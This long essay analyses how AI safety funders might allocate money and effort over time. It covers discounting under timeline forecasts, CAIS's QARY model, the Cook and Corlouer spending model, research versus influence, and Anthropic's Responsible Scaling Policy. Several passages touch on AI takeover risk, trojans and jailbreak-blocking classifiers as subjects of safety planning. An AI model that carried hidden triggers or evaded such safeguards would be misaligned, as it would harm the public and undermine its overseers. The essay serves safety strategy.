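An eight-year project has to do about 4.2 times as much good as a three-year project to be worth the same if h is 25 percent, but only 1.3 times as much if h is 5 percent. A donor who thinks a training programme will eventually produce twice as much research as a direct grant should therefore choose the grant if h is 25 percent and the programme if h is 5 percent.

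The calculation treats late work as worthless, which is too harsh. A student may do useful research before finishing a doctorate, and a good law may still help after transformative AI arrives. The calculation also treats h as fixed, although governance work tries to change it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. If advocates won a policy like this and it cut h from 25 percent to 5 percent, an eight-year project's chance of finishing in time would rise from 10 percent to 66 percent, which would make slow training programmes much more valuable.

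### Early and late work on the same risk

Toby Ord set out the general considerations in 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness, which means that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that a different kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

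Ord also gives four reasons to start early. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it changes course sooner. People who learn a skill early can use it for longer. Early recruits can recruit others, so an hour of movement-building might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research has steps that must be done in order, and adding more researchers at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord is least sure about this last reason.

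Ord concluded that people should spend the decade from 2014 mostly on building the field and choosing its direction, and do more of the direct research afterwards. Some early research was still worthwhile, because it could show whether a danger was real and give the subject enough academic credibility to attract others. This advice relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among the most prominent researchers was 2050. That decade ended in 2024, so even on that schedule the shift towards direct research is now due.

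In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that uncertainty about when AI will arrive strengthens the case for early direct work. If AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so each contribution counts for more. Only people working now can prepare for that case, while people in the future can still prepare for a later arrival.

Cotton-Barratt compared an extra unit of work on two problems, AI that arrives within 20 years (S) and AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now (L):

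v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)]

Here v is the value of the extra work, p is the probability of facing the problem, and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. The last term, r, is the total effort the problem will receive before anyone needs the solution. The formula divides by r because, under logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work is worth less when the total is larger.

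Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed each ratio, and their median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. These guesses imply that extra work on early AI is about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI, even though the researchers thought early AI was only about a fifth as likely.

A second model assumes that work today leads to more work later, so that a 1 percent increase in effort now remains a 1 percent increase later. This model replaces the last two ratios with a single one, past work on the later problem divided by past work on the early one. The median of this ratio was 3, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, so work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and took the result as a weak reason to put more into the early case.

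The guesses differed so much that the first model can support almost any conclusion. Combining the lowest answer to each question gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150. The first ratio has probably risen since 2015, because the early period runs until 2035 and many forecasters now expect very capable AI before then. If early and later arrival are equally likely and the other medians stay the same, the two models give 15 and 3, so both favour preparing for early AI. The other medians have probably changed too. Far more people work on near-term AI safety now than in 2015, so an extra person contributes less.

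### A common unit for research programmes

These models compare broad kinds of work. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and builds the field, tried to compare particular programmes using a unit called the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work done now, on a topic of standard relevance, by an average research scientist at the peak of their career. The model uses several weights to convert other research into QARYs.

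| Weight | What counts as 1 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 2,000 hours (40 a week for 50 weeks) | Half-time work counts as 0.5. |
| Type of researcher | A research scientist | A professor counts as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1. |
| Ability | The average machine-learning researcher | An unusually productive scientist might count as 10. |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them | Work on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) counts as 10. Work with little bearing on safety counts as 0. |
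| Productivity | The peak of the person's career | A student halfway through a PhD counts as about 0.5. |
| Time | Research today | Research a year from now counts as 0.8. |
| Staying in the field | Certainty that the person still works in AI | The weight falls as people leave. |

The first weights multiply a total that the model adds up over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = type × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time × staying) dt

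CAIS calculates this total with and without the programme. The difference is the benefit, and the score is that benefit divided by the programme's cost in millions of dollars.

CAIS illustrates the method with an imaginary $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each of whom has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist. They graduate in two years and work for the next 58, on robustness if they took part and on something irrelevant if they did not. Without a discount for time, each participant adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. All ten add 11.6, or 58 per $1m. If research loses 20 percent of its value with each year of delay, the 58 years shrink to the equivalent of about 2.9, and the score falls to about 2.9 per $1m.

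The table gives CAIS's results for real programmes, two hypothetical ones and two direct research grants.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme and scholarship for high-school students | $9m | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Direct grant to a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
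| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Direct grant to a research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| The same workshop with a smaller budget (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
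| Prize for research on stopping models from seeking power (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that a dollar spent on the social did about 6,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on Atlas. Much of the gap comes from cost per person. The event cost about $15 per attendee. Many attendees were professors, whose work the estimates count tenfold, and their universities kept paying their salaries. The direct grants look expensive by comparison because they pay for the researcher's time.

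The score also depends on how much a social event changes what people work on, which nobody measured. CAIS asked practitioners how they thought each programme affected participants' research, then adjusted the answers for consistency. It called this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. Its rough count of attendees included anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. A commenter who ran the code was surprised that a single event could add about half a QARY per person.

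According to CAIS, switching between two plausible views about which research is relevant could change a programme's score more than a thousandfold, which is almost as wide as the whole range in the table. The weights reflect CAIS's opinions, and CAIS ran several of the programmes itself. Atlas had aims besides safety research, and its organisers were too busy to check the figures, although CAIS tried to be generous where it was unsure.

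The scores also do not show what a larger budget would achieve. A conference can hold only so many socials, so a donor could not buy 290,000 QARYs by spending $10m on them. CAIS expected additional money to be better spent on a workshop or prize, and did not conclude that it should run only socials. The model leaves out interactions between programmes and anything the organisers learn from running them. CAIS presented it as a starting point for discussion and asked people who disagreed to publish their own models.

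### Why the discount rate changes the order

The 20 percent yearly discount makes research today worth about six times as much as the same research eight years from now, because 0.8⁸ is about 0.17. CAIS based the rate mainly on how research fields grow. New topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so early researchers influence many later ones. CAIS reasoned that if research on how neural networks work internally had started a year earlier, that field might now have 20 percent more researchers. It also considered a rate of 30 percent plausible.

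Other people think that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models, or ideas that nobody has had yet. Their discount rate for research could be negative. Someone who thinks research becomes 20 percent more valuable each year would value a year of research today the same as 0.23 years of research eight years from now.

Suppose a workshop produces one year of research now, and a student programme at the same cost produces four years of research eight years from now. At an annual discount rate of 20 percent, the student programme is worth 4 × 0.168, or about 0.67 years of research today, so the workshop is better. At 10 percent it is worth about 1.7 years, so the student programme is better. The ranking changes at about 16 percent, and no evidence is precise enough to show whether the right rate is above or below that.

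CAIS found similar reversals. Student programmes could rank above professional ones when the discount rate was low enough, and at very low rates the undergraduate stipends ranked first. Among the student programmes, the university group ranked first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones, because some of its members were already PhD students and would produce research sooner. The three real programmes for professionals kept their order at every rate, since all three aimed to influence research straight away.

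The model can't help choose between research and governance at any discount rate, because it gives policy work no value. CAIS acknowledged that the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders has zero value in the model. If a fellowship persuaded a good researcher to leave research and advise a senator, that would count as a loss in the model.

One remedy CAIS suggested is a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods. If an advocate costs $200,000 a year, $1m pays for five years of advocacy. At one QARY per year, advocacy scores 5, about the same as Atlas. At 100 QARYs per year, it scores 500, more than any student programme in the table. The result of the comparison therefore depends largely on the exchange rate chosen.

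### The 2026 forecasts

CAIS said that shorter timelines would justify a higher discount, and forecasts have shortened since 2023. They also vary widely, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August the project published slightly shorter forecasts, including one from Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead.

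The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, gives the longest timeline among the recent forecasts. The forecasts from users of the forecasting platform Metaculus and from Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) fall between the longest and the shortest.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
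|---|---|---|
| Halstead, AI Futures Project, August | Automated coder | 60 percent by January 2030, 80 percent by January 2035 |
| Metaculus users, July | First general AI system | November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Ord, March | AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, and could take over the world if misaligned | Median of 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years |
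| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, April to May | AI that beats 90 percent of professionals at nearly all desk work, for at most five times the cost | 80 percent before 2100. If it happens, a median of 2050 and a 25 percent chance by 2039 |

Halstead's 60 percent is equivalent to a chance of about 24 percent a year until 2030. Ord gives a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, or about 4 percent a year. The two columns of this section's first table are therefore close to what two informed people believed in the same year. The columns exaggerate their disagreement, though, because an automated coder would probably arrive before transformative AI. The AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

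Part of the August forecast extrapolates from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. If uplift is now 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, reaching 20 at the same growth rate would take almost four years.

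Both groups have already made visible mistakes. In the survey, the median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3 hours and 24 minutes. METR had measured an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, judges that events have moved only 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*.

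Ord argues that planners should accept this uncertainty instead of picking a side. Doing so makes long projects look more valuable. If a donor thinks that h is equally likely to be 5 percent or 25 percent, an eight-year project has a 38 percent chance of being in time, the average of 66 and 10. A donor who used the middle rate of 15 percent would get 27 percent and undervalue the project. The project's high chance of being in time if timelines are long partly makes up for its low chance if they are short.

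Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. If there is a one in five chance that it will be too late, the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, lists choosing the plan that minimises regret as a common error. Writing a book can be a good decision even though the author would regret it if the book came out too late.

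Ord accepts that direct safety and governance work has an extra advantage now because it is probably more neglected than it will be later. In some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing late. Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for early AI, but suspects that people already in AI safety may be doing too much to prepare for it. Longer timelines also mean that the officials and companies advocates deal with today may no longer matter when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2035, that will be two presidential terms after the current one.

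Some people give short timelines extra weight because they think their work can change more if AI comes soon. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that the value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. If AI arrives later, progress is likely to be slower, which may make it easier for institutions to handle the other problems AI brings. Preventing a takeover would then save a better future. This weakens the case for concentrating on the next few years, but for someone who thinks h is 25 percent, the difference in value would have to be very large to reverse it.

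Forecasts also change the QARY results. If CAIS's 20 percent covers only the growth of the field, the chance of being too late, h, is a further discount. With h at 5 percent, a year of research today is worth about nine years of research done eight years from now. With h at 25 percent, it is worth about 60. Programmes for high-school students then look hopeless unless they cost almost nothing, and working with people who already have research jobs looks much better. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* calculates how much a funder should spend each year.

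### When AI does the research

Shorter timelines are one reason to doubt slow training programmes. Another is that AI systems may do the work before the trainees are ready. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also has unusually good access to AI, so the share in an ordinary safety group is probably lower.

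One reading is that new junior researchers are now worth less, because AI systems can take over the routine technical work they usually begin with. A student who starts a doctorate now will finish after several more generations of models. In the QARY model, this would lower the weights for junior researchers and steepen the discount on their later work.

The other reading is that people who can direct AI systems are worth more. If AI does 26 percent of the human labour in a research project and needs no supervision, the same staff can do about 1.35 times as much research (1 ÷ 0.74). If it does 90 percent, they can do ten times as much. The real gains would be smaller because supervision takes time, but the work that still needs a person would limit how much research gets done. Someone who can choose good questions and notice AI systems' mistakes would be extremely valuable until the systems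 could do that too.

It is hard to say how long that would take. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at "research taste", or judgement about what is worth trying, on tasks with checkable answers. Many questions in alignment have no checkable answer, which is why Resolution raises concerns about errors of judgement. Halstead also thinks it plausible that the AI systems' own reasoning and alignment will be the bottleneck to fully automating coding, in which case companies would need skilled supervisors for longer.

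Both readings favour training people to judge and manage research over training them to carry out routine experiments. They also favour mid-career scientists, who need less time to become useful. But experienced supervisors start out as beginners, so a field that stops taking on beginners will run short of supervisors in about eight years. If h is 25 percent, there is only a 10 percent chance that transformative AI will take longer than that to arrive, so the shortage hardly matters. If h is 5 percent, the chance is 66 percent, and cutting the junior programmes now would probably be a mistake.

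## Whether safety research and influence can replace each other

How much a donor should worry about having safety research without influence over AI developers, or influence without research, depends on whether the two can replace each other. Researchers might find a reliable way to align very powerful AI, but the first company to build such AI might ignore their work. Alternatively, every frontier developer might be ready to follow expert advice while the experts have no method to recommend.

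Safety research and influence are substitutes if either is enough by itself, and the donor should then fund whichever is cheaper. If each is useless without the other, they are complements, and the donor should fund whichever is scarcer, even if it costs much more.

### Where one could do the work of the other

Research needs less influence behind it when developers lose little by using the results. The "safety tax" is what a developer gives up, in money or performance, to make a system safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who race to build a new AI system and divide the computing power they buy between safety and performance. If a new method made systems safe with no loss of money or performance, developers would have little reason to skimp on safety, and a law requiring it would add little. If the method reduced performance by a tenth, a developer in a close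 race might well refuse to use it. Influence can also fail in this model, since a subsidy for a safety-conscious developer may not make AI safer if its competitors are nearly as safety-conscious.

Influence depends less on safety research when it can stop development altogether. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) describes each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, which ends at the most powerful system it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, restraint holds the frontier back, and risk evaluation shows where both are.

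Enough restraint could forever keep the most capable AI systems within the range that can be built safely, but people would then give up some of the main benefits of superintelligence, an outcome Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure". Getting those benefits safely takes safety progress and enough restraint to avoid unsafe systems in the meantime. So influence can replace research for someone who would accept a permanent ban, but it only allows more time for research for someone who wants superintelligence eventually. As Carlsmith understands it, even MIRI's leaders see a global pause as a first step, to be followed by enhancing human intelligence, perhaps by running copies of human brains on computers.

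Halting AI development may be the simplest plan, but a plan that depends on few conditions can still be unlikely to work. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four possible futures and favoured building an off switch and halting development, which depends on the fewest conditions. If a halt depends on one condition with a 5 percent chance of being met, it is less likely to succeed than a plan with four independent conditions that each have a 60 percent chance. The second plan would succeed about 13 percent of the time.

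### A formula for substitution

In October 2022 Tristan Cook, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Guillaume Corlouer published a model that, unlike the QARY model, counts influence as well as research. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. It combines the two in a single quantity called preparedness:

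S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

S is preparedness, R is the stock of research and I is the stock of influence. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much research matters relative to influence, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists use the same formula for inputs such as workers and machines.

Suppose the two matter equally (γ = 0.5), and the field has 4 units of research and 1 of influence. If ρ is 1, the formula is a simple average, so preparedness is 2.5 and an extra unit of either adds 0.5. If ρ is −1, preparedness is only 1.6, because the shortage of influence limits it. Research then adds 0.08 per unit at the margin and influence adds 1.28, which is sixteen times as much.

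| ρ | Preparedness | Gain per unit of research | Gain per unit of influence | Influence ÷ research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 (Cook's guess) | 2.15 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 2.6 |
| 0 (the limit as ρ approaches 0) | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 1.28 | 16 |
| −10 (very poor substitutes) | 1.07 | Almost nothing | 1.07 | About 4 million |

The last column also gives the highest price worth paying for influence, relative to research. If ρ is −1, influence is the better buy until a unit costs 16 times as much as a unit of research. This advantage shrinks as the donor buys more influence and disappears once the stocks of influence and research are equal.

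In general, the ratio in the last column is [(1 − γ) ÷ γ] × (R ÷ I)^(1 − ρ). When γ is 0.5 and ρ is 0, this is R ÷ I, as under the logarithmic rule. People who argue that implementation deserves the next dollar because it gets less than a tenth as much money as research are therefore assuming, in effect, that ρ is about 0. If the stock of research were also ten times the stock of influence, a unit of influence would be worth 10 times as much as a unit of research on that assumption. It would be worth 5 times as much if ρ were 0.3, and 100 times as much if ρ were −1.

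### From money to a chance of success

Cook and Corlouer imagine a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence and how much to save. Research here includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence includes laws and personal connections to developers, so ecosystem-building can add to either research or influence.

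Three equations describe how the stocks change each year. With Cook's best guesses filled in and money in millions of dollars, they are:

- Money: M′ = rM − x_R − x_I
- Research: R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R
- Influence: I′ = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25I

M′, R′ and I′ are the yearly changes, and x_R and x_I are the amounts spent on research and influence. The growth rate of money, r, starts at 20 percent a year and falls towards 8.5 percent. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 produce diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget speeds up research growth by 23 percent, and doubling the influence budget speeds up influence growth by 15 percent. The term I^0.3 makes it easier for people who already have influence to gain more.

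In the model, influence loses half its value in 2.8 years, because the developers that funders know may fall behind others. Research takes about 23 years to lose half its value. Influence also becomes more expensive as more groups compete for it, an effect the model represents with c. Cook guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60 percent as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy only 2 percent as much.

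Suppose the funder has 40 units of research and 10 of influence, and spends $240m on each in 2022. Research gains about 5.2 units and loses 1.2 as old results become less relevant, a net increase of 4. Influence gains about 3.6 units, but 2.5 of those replace influence that has worn off, so the net increase is 1.1. With γ at 0.6 and ρ at 0.3, preparedness rises from 24.6 to 27.1.

The next step turns preparedness into a chance of success, meaning that AGI arrives without causing an existential catastrophe:

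Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve, where S₀ is the preparedness at which success and failure are equally likely and l sets the steepness. In the medium-difficulty case, l is 0.1 and the chance of success would have been 10 percent if AGI had arrived in 2022. The year of spending in the example raises that chance to about 12.5 percent. Extra work helps most in the middle of the curve. Another unit of preparedness adds 2.5 percentage points when the chance of success is 50 percent, compared with about 0.9 points when it is 10 percent.

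Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the last step averages over the possible dates:

U = ∫₀^∞ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and d is a discount of 2 percent a year for other disasters that would make the work pointless. A computer then searches for the spending schedule that maximizes U.

### How much to spend, and on which

The table shows the average share of the endowment to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, according to the model. The figure in brackets is the improvement in U over spending 2 percent a year on research and 2 percent on influence indefinitely. Cook and Corlouer give more than one spending rate for two of the hard cases, so those cells show a range.

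| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent (easy) | 25 percent (+38 percent) | 18 percent (+18 percent) | 15 percent (+12 percent) |
| 10 percent (medium) | 30 percent (+39 percent) | 12 percent (+15 percent) | 10 percent (+12 percent) |
| 4 percent (hard) | 35 percent (+12 percent) | 6 to 8 percent (+6 percent) | 5 to 9 percent (+2 percent) |

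Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent a year, and the best rate in their model was higher in every case. A harder problem raises the best rate if AGI is likely soon and lowers it if AGI is likely to come later. The shape of the success curve probably explains this. When the chance of success is very low, a little more preparedness hardly raises it, so a funder with decades to spare does better by letting the money grow first.

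In all nine cases, research and influence each get roughly half the money. After 2030, spending on influence falls faster than spending on research because competition has made influence so expensive. The even split depends on guesses about diminishing returns, and Cook and Corlouer warn that other guesses could easily change it.

The best spending plan also depends on ρ, which measures how easily research and influence can replace each other. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research, because it lasts longer and has weaker diminishing returns. If they are very poor substitutes, the funder should spend quickly to build up influence, because the field already has much more research after accounting for the weights. Funders who disagree only about ρ can therefore disagree about whether influence is a poor use of money or the most urgent one.

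These results assume that AGI arrives without warning. In another version, the funder gets a "fire alarm" when AGI is close. Spending a tenth of the remaining money over six months of warning gives a result 36 percent better than with no warning, and spending a fifth over a year gives a result 56 percent better. Cook and Corlouer were surprised that the possibility of a warning also makes it better to spend more beforehand.

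In November 2022 Cook added a test that drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8 percent before and 6 percent after. For a funder who doesn't trust any one set of guesses, these figures are a better guide than the 35 percent, though they came from few samples. The test fixed the split at half and half, so it gives no evidence on whether an even split is best.

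A second model uses capacity (such as people, skills and trust) and direct work that soon goes out of date, instead of research and influence. This is closer to the choice between ecosystem-building and direct work. In this model, the funder should turn 5 to 10 percent of capacity into direct work each year if the median arrival date is 2030, and at most about 3 percent if it is 2040 or 2050.

### What a better forecast is worth

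The best spending schedule depends so much on when AGI arrives that it might be worth studying timelines first. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) considered a funder undecided between a short forecast with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. The value of switching forecasts is how much better the new schedule is than the old one, judged by the new forecast.

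A funder who switches from being nearly certain of the medium forecast to being nearly certain of the short one improves the outcome by about 40 percent, while switching the other way improves it by about 20 percent. The largest gains go to funders who face a hard problem and were wrongly confident of short timelines, because they would otherwise have spent money they later needed.

Changing the funder's confidence by less than ten percentage points is worth almost nothing, and even going from 40 to 60 percent helps very little. Forecasting research is therefore worth funding mainly when it might overturn a confident view. Cook also thought funders were spending too slowly even for the medium forecast, so they had reason to spend faster under either forecast. Metaculus users have since moved most of the way from the medium forecast to the short one.

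### How far to trust the numbers

The main model has about 40 inputs that users can set. Cook writes of the guesses for them, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." Some of the ranges are very wide. For example, Cook's 90 percent range for the decay of influence corresponds to a half-life of 12 weeks to 4.6 years. Cook set ρ to 0.3 without using data, based only on the judgement that the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing developers.

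The funding estimates are also out of date. Cook and Corlouer started with about $32bn of wealth among donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and assumed that at least $4bn of it was for AI safety. More than half of the $32bn was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which vanished when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. Halving the starting money lowers U from 0.32 to 0.22. Without that fortune, the donors' wealth would have grown by about 7 percent a year since 2015 instead of 21 percent. Slower growth lowers the recommended spending rate, but even when Cook and Corlouer assumed 5 percent growth, the recommended rate was higher than what funders were spending.

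They consider the model's treatment of outside research its biggest weakness, especially for people who expect AGI to take a long time. The model can include only crudely the safety research that universities and AI companies do without the funder's money. If outsiders were about to solve the technical problem anyway, the funder's own research would add little, and the money might do more good if spent on persuading developers to use the solution.

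The economist Phil Trammell found a mistake in how the model treats the warning period. The model uses a smaller exponent to represent worse returns during the warning, but whether this gives a smaller result depends on the units of money. For example, 100^0.05 is less than 100^0.3, so $100m buys less research during the warning than before it. Written as $0.1bn, the same sum appears to buy more, because 0.1^0.05 is greater than 0.1^0.3. Cook later agreed that this part was "subtly problematic" and had not recalculated it, so the gains of 36 and 56 percent are unreliable. The results in the table are unaffected because they assume no spending during a warning.

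Trammell also questioned the assumption of a single funder. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how the others will respond. If one donor moves money into influence and another then moves money out of it, the overall split may hardly change. Cook thought the simplification worked well enough because AI safety funders share a goal. The model also assumes that there is always more work to fund, though its quality gradually falls. In practice, a funder might run out of good projects or damage the field's reputation by spending carelessly.

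The price of influence probably rises less smoothly than the model assumes. *We need unhobbled donors*, written a few months before the 2026 midterm elections, argues that a dollar can buy things in 2026 that it won't buy in 2028, because political opportunities are closing. That fits the model's rising price, but the elections favoured candidates who back AI regulation, which may have made influence cheaper for a while. A funder who had spent everything before November would have missed any lower price.

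### When influence changes the pace

The model's most serious omission, for a comparison with governance work, is that influence cannot delay AGI. Cook and Corlouer expected that funders could not delay it enough to matter much, at least if AGI came soon. They also define research as the ability to make AGI go well given complete control over the system, except the power to postpone its use indefinitely. This excludes a lasting halt, the case in which influence could most plausibly replace research.

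A shorter delay would make safety research and influence more like complements, because it would give researchers more time with each generation of AI systems. *Against racing to AGI* adds that fierce competition gives developers a reason to assign most of their people and AI systems to capabilities, which leaves fewer for safety. Less competition could therefore mean more safety researchers as well as more time.

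*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a follow-up to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes both effects. Its hypothetical developer gives 50 percent of its computing power to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Without intervention, the developer takes 18 months to get from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top human experts. A regulator can make the developer move computing power to safety research from either of the other two uses.

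Moving computing power from customers to safety research leaves the development schedule unchanged. Moving it from capability research slows development, but halving the computing power for capability research reduces the pace by only about 29 percent. Safety researchers then learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but people are exposed for longer to the danger at each level, and customers wait longer for better models.

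In the main scenario, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of normal services, and the developer does relatively more of the extra safety research early on. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. In both cases the cumulative hazard falls by roughly half. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

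In this model, the company gives the extra research computing power only because the regulator can make it do so. The research therefore depends on influence, even though research might seem to account for nearly all of the benefit.

The small benefit from slowing down also depends on how computing power is divided at the start. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power did not go to serving paying customers. If capability research takes more than 64 percent, diverting computing power from it to safety involves less sacrifice than diverting it from other uses, and slowing capability research becomes more attractive. Gan presents the figures as a scenario built on judgements about risk, not as estimates of the real danger. A regulator would also have trouble telling safety research from capability research, and some work is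 both.

The level of influence can also determine which research is worth doing. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five plans that need progressively less political will. The estimated risk of AI takeover ranges from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. In Plan E almost nobody is making a dedicated effort to reduce the risk, so the priority is to create more political will. In Plan D a small team inside an AI company is working on the risk with limited computing power. Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plan D and the slightly better supported Plan C. If that is right, researchers should look for methods that a small team could use with little money or support from its company, and a donor should check that such a team exists before funding work on those methods.

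## Whether developers and governments act on evidence and commitments

A safety team inside an AI company can use only the time and computing power its managers allow. Outside evaluators have even less control, and advocates need a legislature to pass their bills. Every strategy therefore depends on someone with power giving something up. In the earlier example chain, a test was worth about eight times as much to someone who thought developers had an 80 percent chance of acting on bad results as to someone who thought the chance was 10 percent. Since 2023, companies have been making promises about how they will respond to bad results, so we can now compare both guesses with what the companies did.

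### If-then commitments

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on policies built from if-then commitments, which require a developer to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and committed to pausing if its models outgrew its protections. The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but leaving ASL-4 and above mostly for later.

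In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that the policy would push its staff to build protections and that rivals would copy it. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give companies and governments a reason to act together, and that governments would see the danger and help by the time the necessary protections were too hard for one company.

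Rivals copied Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks.

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cases where another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to. Anthropic might then lower its own protections, acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Yet *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which introduced that version, still described a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

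### What the policy got Anthropic to do

In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model would give little help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon, so it turned on its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, argues that the company would not have resisted jailbreaks so well without something like its scaling policy. Researchers had to build the classifiers, engineers had to run them cheaply, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate.

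Karnofsky is less sure that this was the best use of the effort. The same policy led Anthropic to focus on a few measures to prevent theft of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it may have neglected duller security improvements as a result. Karnofsky makes this criticism even though he helped design the policy.

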